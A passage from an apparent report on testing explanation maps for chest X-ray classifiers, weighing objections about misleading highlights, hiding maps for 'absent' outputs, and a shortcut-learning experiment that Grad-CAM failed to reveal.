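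The ten-point checklist in *When Explanations Lie* includes testing on outside data and looking for highlights on artefacts, but not checking maps of healthy patients. All the maps in the tutorial come from X-rays labelled as pneumonia. Weight randomisation and overlap with expert outlines have similar gaps, as described in the chapter on chest X-ray benchmarks.

### If the map only explains the model

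A developer could object that the protocol tests the wrong thing, because an explanation map shows how the model reached its score, whether or not the patient has the disease. A map that highlights a drain in red on a healthy patient's X-ray would then be a correct explanation of a bad prediction. Penalising it would encourage developers to make maps that look medically sensible instead of maps that accurately reflect the model.

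The last part of this objection is convincing. Jin and colleagues argue that expert outlines can't serve as the correct answer for an explanation, because a truthful map may reveal a flaw in the model or an unknown pattern. They warn that choosing methods for plausibility alone could produce maps that lead doctors to accept wrong predictions. The protocol should therefore not give a map a better score because its highlight moves from the drain to where a different patient's lung collapsed, or to a more believable part of a healthy chest. Step 5 counts the drain case as a false positive, which is the model's error, and step 6 tests whether the map is truthful.

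The objection doesn't justify the red patch on the image of the patient whom the model correctly cleared. Bright red suggests that the region strongly affected the model's score, but altering it barely changed the score. The display is therefore misleading about both the model and the patient.

Who sees the map also matters, because a radiologist has to decide whether the patient is ill, while a developer is looking for faults. Jin and colleagues describe clinicians using the plausibility of a map to decide whether to accept the model's suggestion. A company that sells the map for that purpose should measure how the map affects clinicians' decisions, even if its instructions describe only the model.

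### If hiding the map hides the error

The second objection is that a company could lower its false-response rate by hiding the maps that expose a faulty model. One neurosurgeon in the study by Jin and colleagues said that if a system based its prediction on areas outside the tumour, they would "definitely not trust that system" but would be "very reassured" to have that information.

When the model reports a pneumothorax because of a drain, the red patch on the drain is the radiologist's only visual clue to the mistake. This is a good reason not to set a target of zero highlights for false positives. The protocol counts that patch separately but doesn't require the company to remove it. The case for hiding maps is stronger when the model correctly reports "absent", because there is no mistake for the map to reveal.

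However, the software can't distinguish its correct "absent" outputs from its incorrect ones, so hiding the maps for all of them would also hide any hint of missed disease. A compromise would be to hide these maps by default but let the radiologist open them, with the condition, the score and the word "absent" printed on each. The company would then have to test that view too, because radiologists could see it. Developers could keep all the maps for their own checks.

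The objection also assumes that maps reliably show what the model used. In *When Explanations Lie*, Kirscher trained a small network on children's chest X-rays with a bright square added to one corner. The square was at the top left if the child had pneumonia and at the bottom right if not. The network correctly classified every test image with a square but only 67% of those without one, so it relied on the squares.

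| Method | Share of attribution on the square, in one pneumonia X-ray |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 57% |
| Covering one region at a time | Almost 100% |

The square covered 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM gave it hardly more highlighting than an evenly coloured map would have. A doctor looking at that map would have had little reason to suspect the network. But when Kirscher greyed out the corners, the probability of pneumonia that the network gave this X-ray fell from almost 100% to 40%.

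Altering the image therefore exposed an error that a widely used kind of map did not show. A developer can repeat this test on thousands of images before the product reaches a hospital, without relying on a doctor to notice a corner highlighted in red on one of them.
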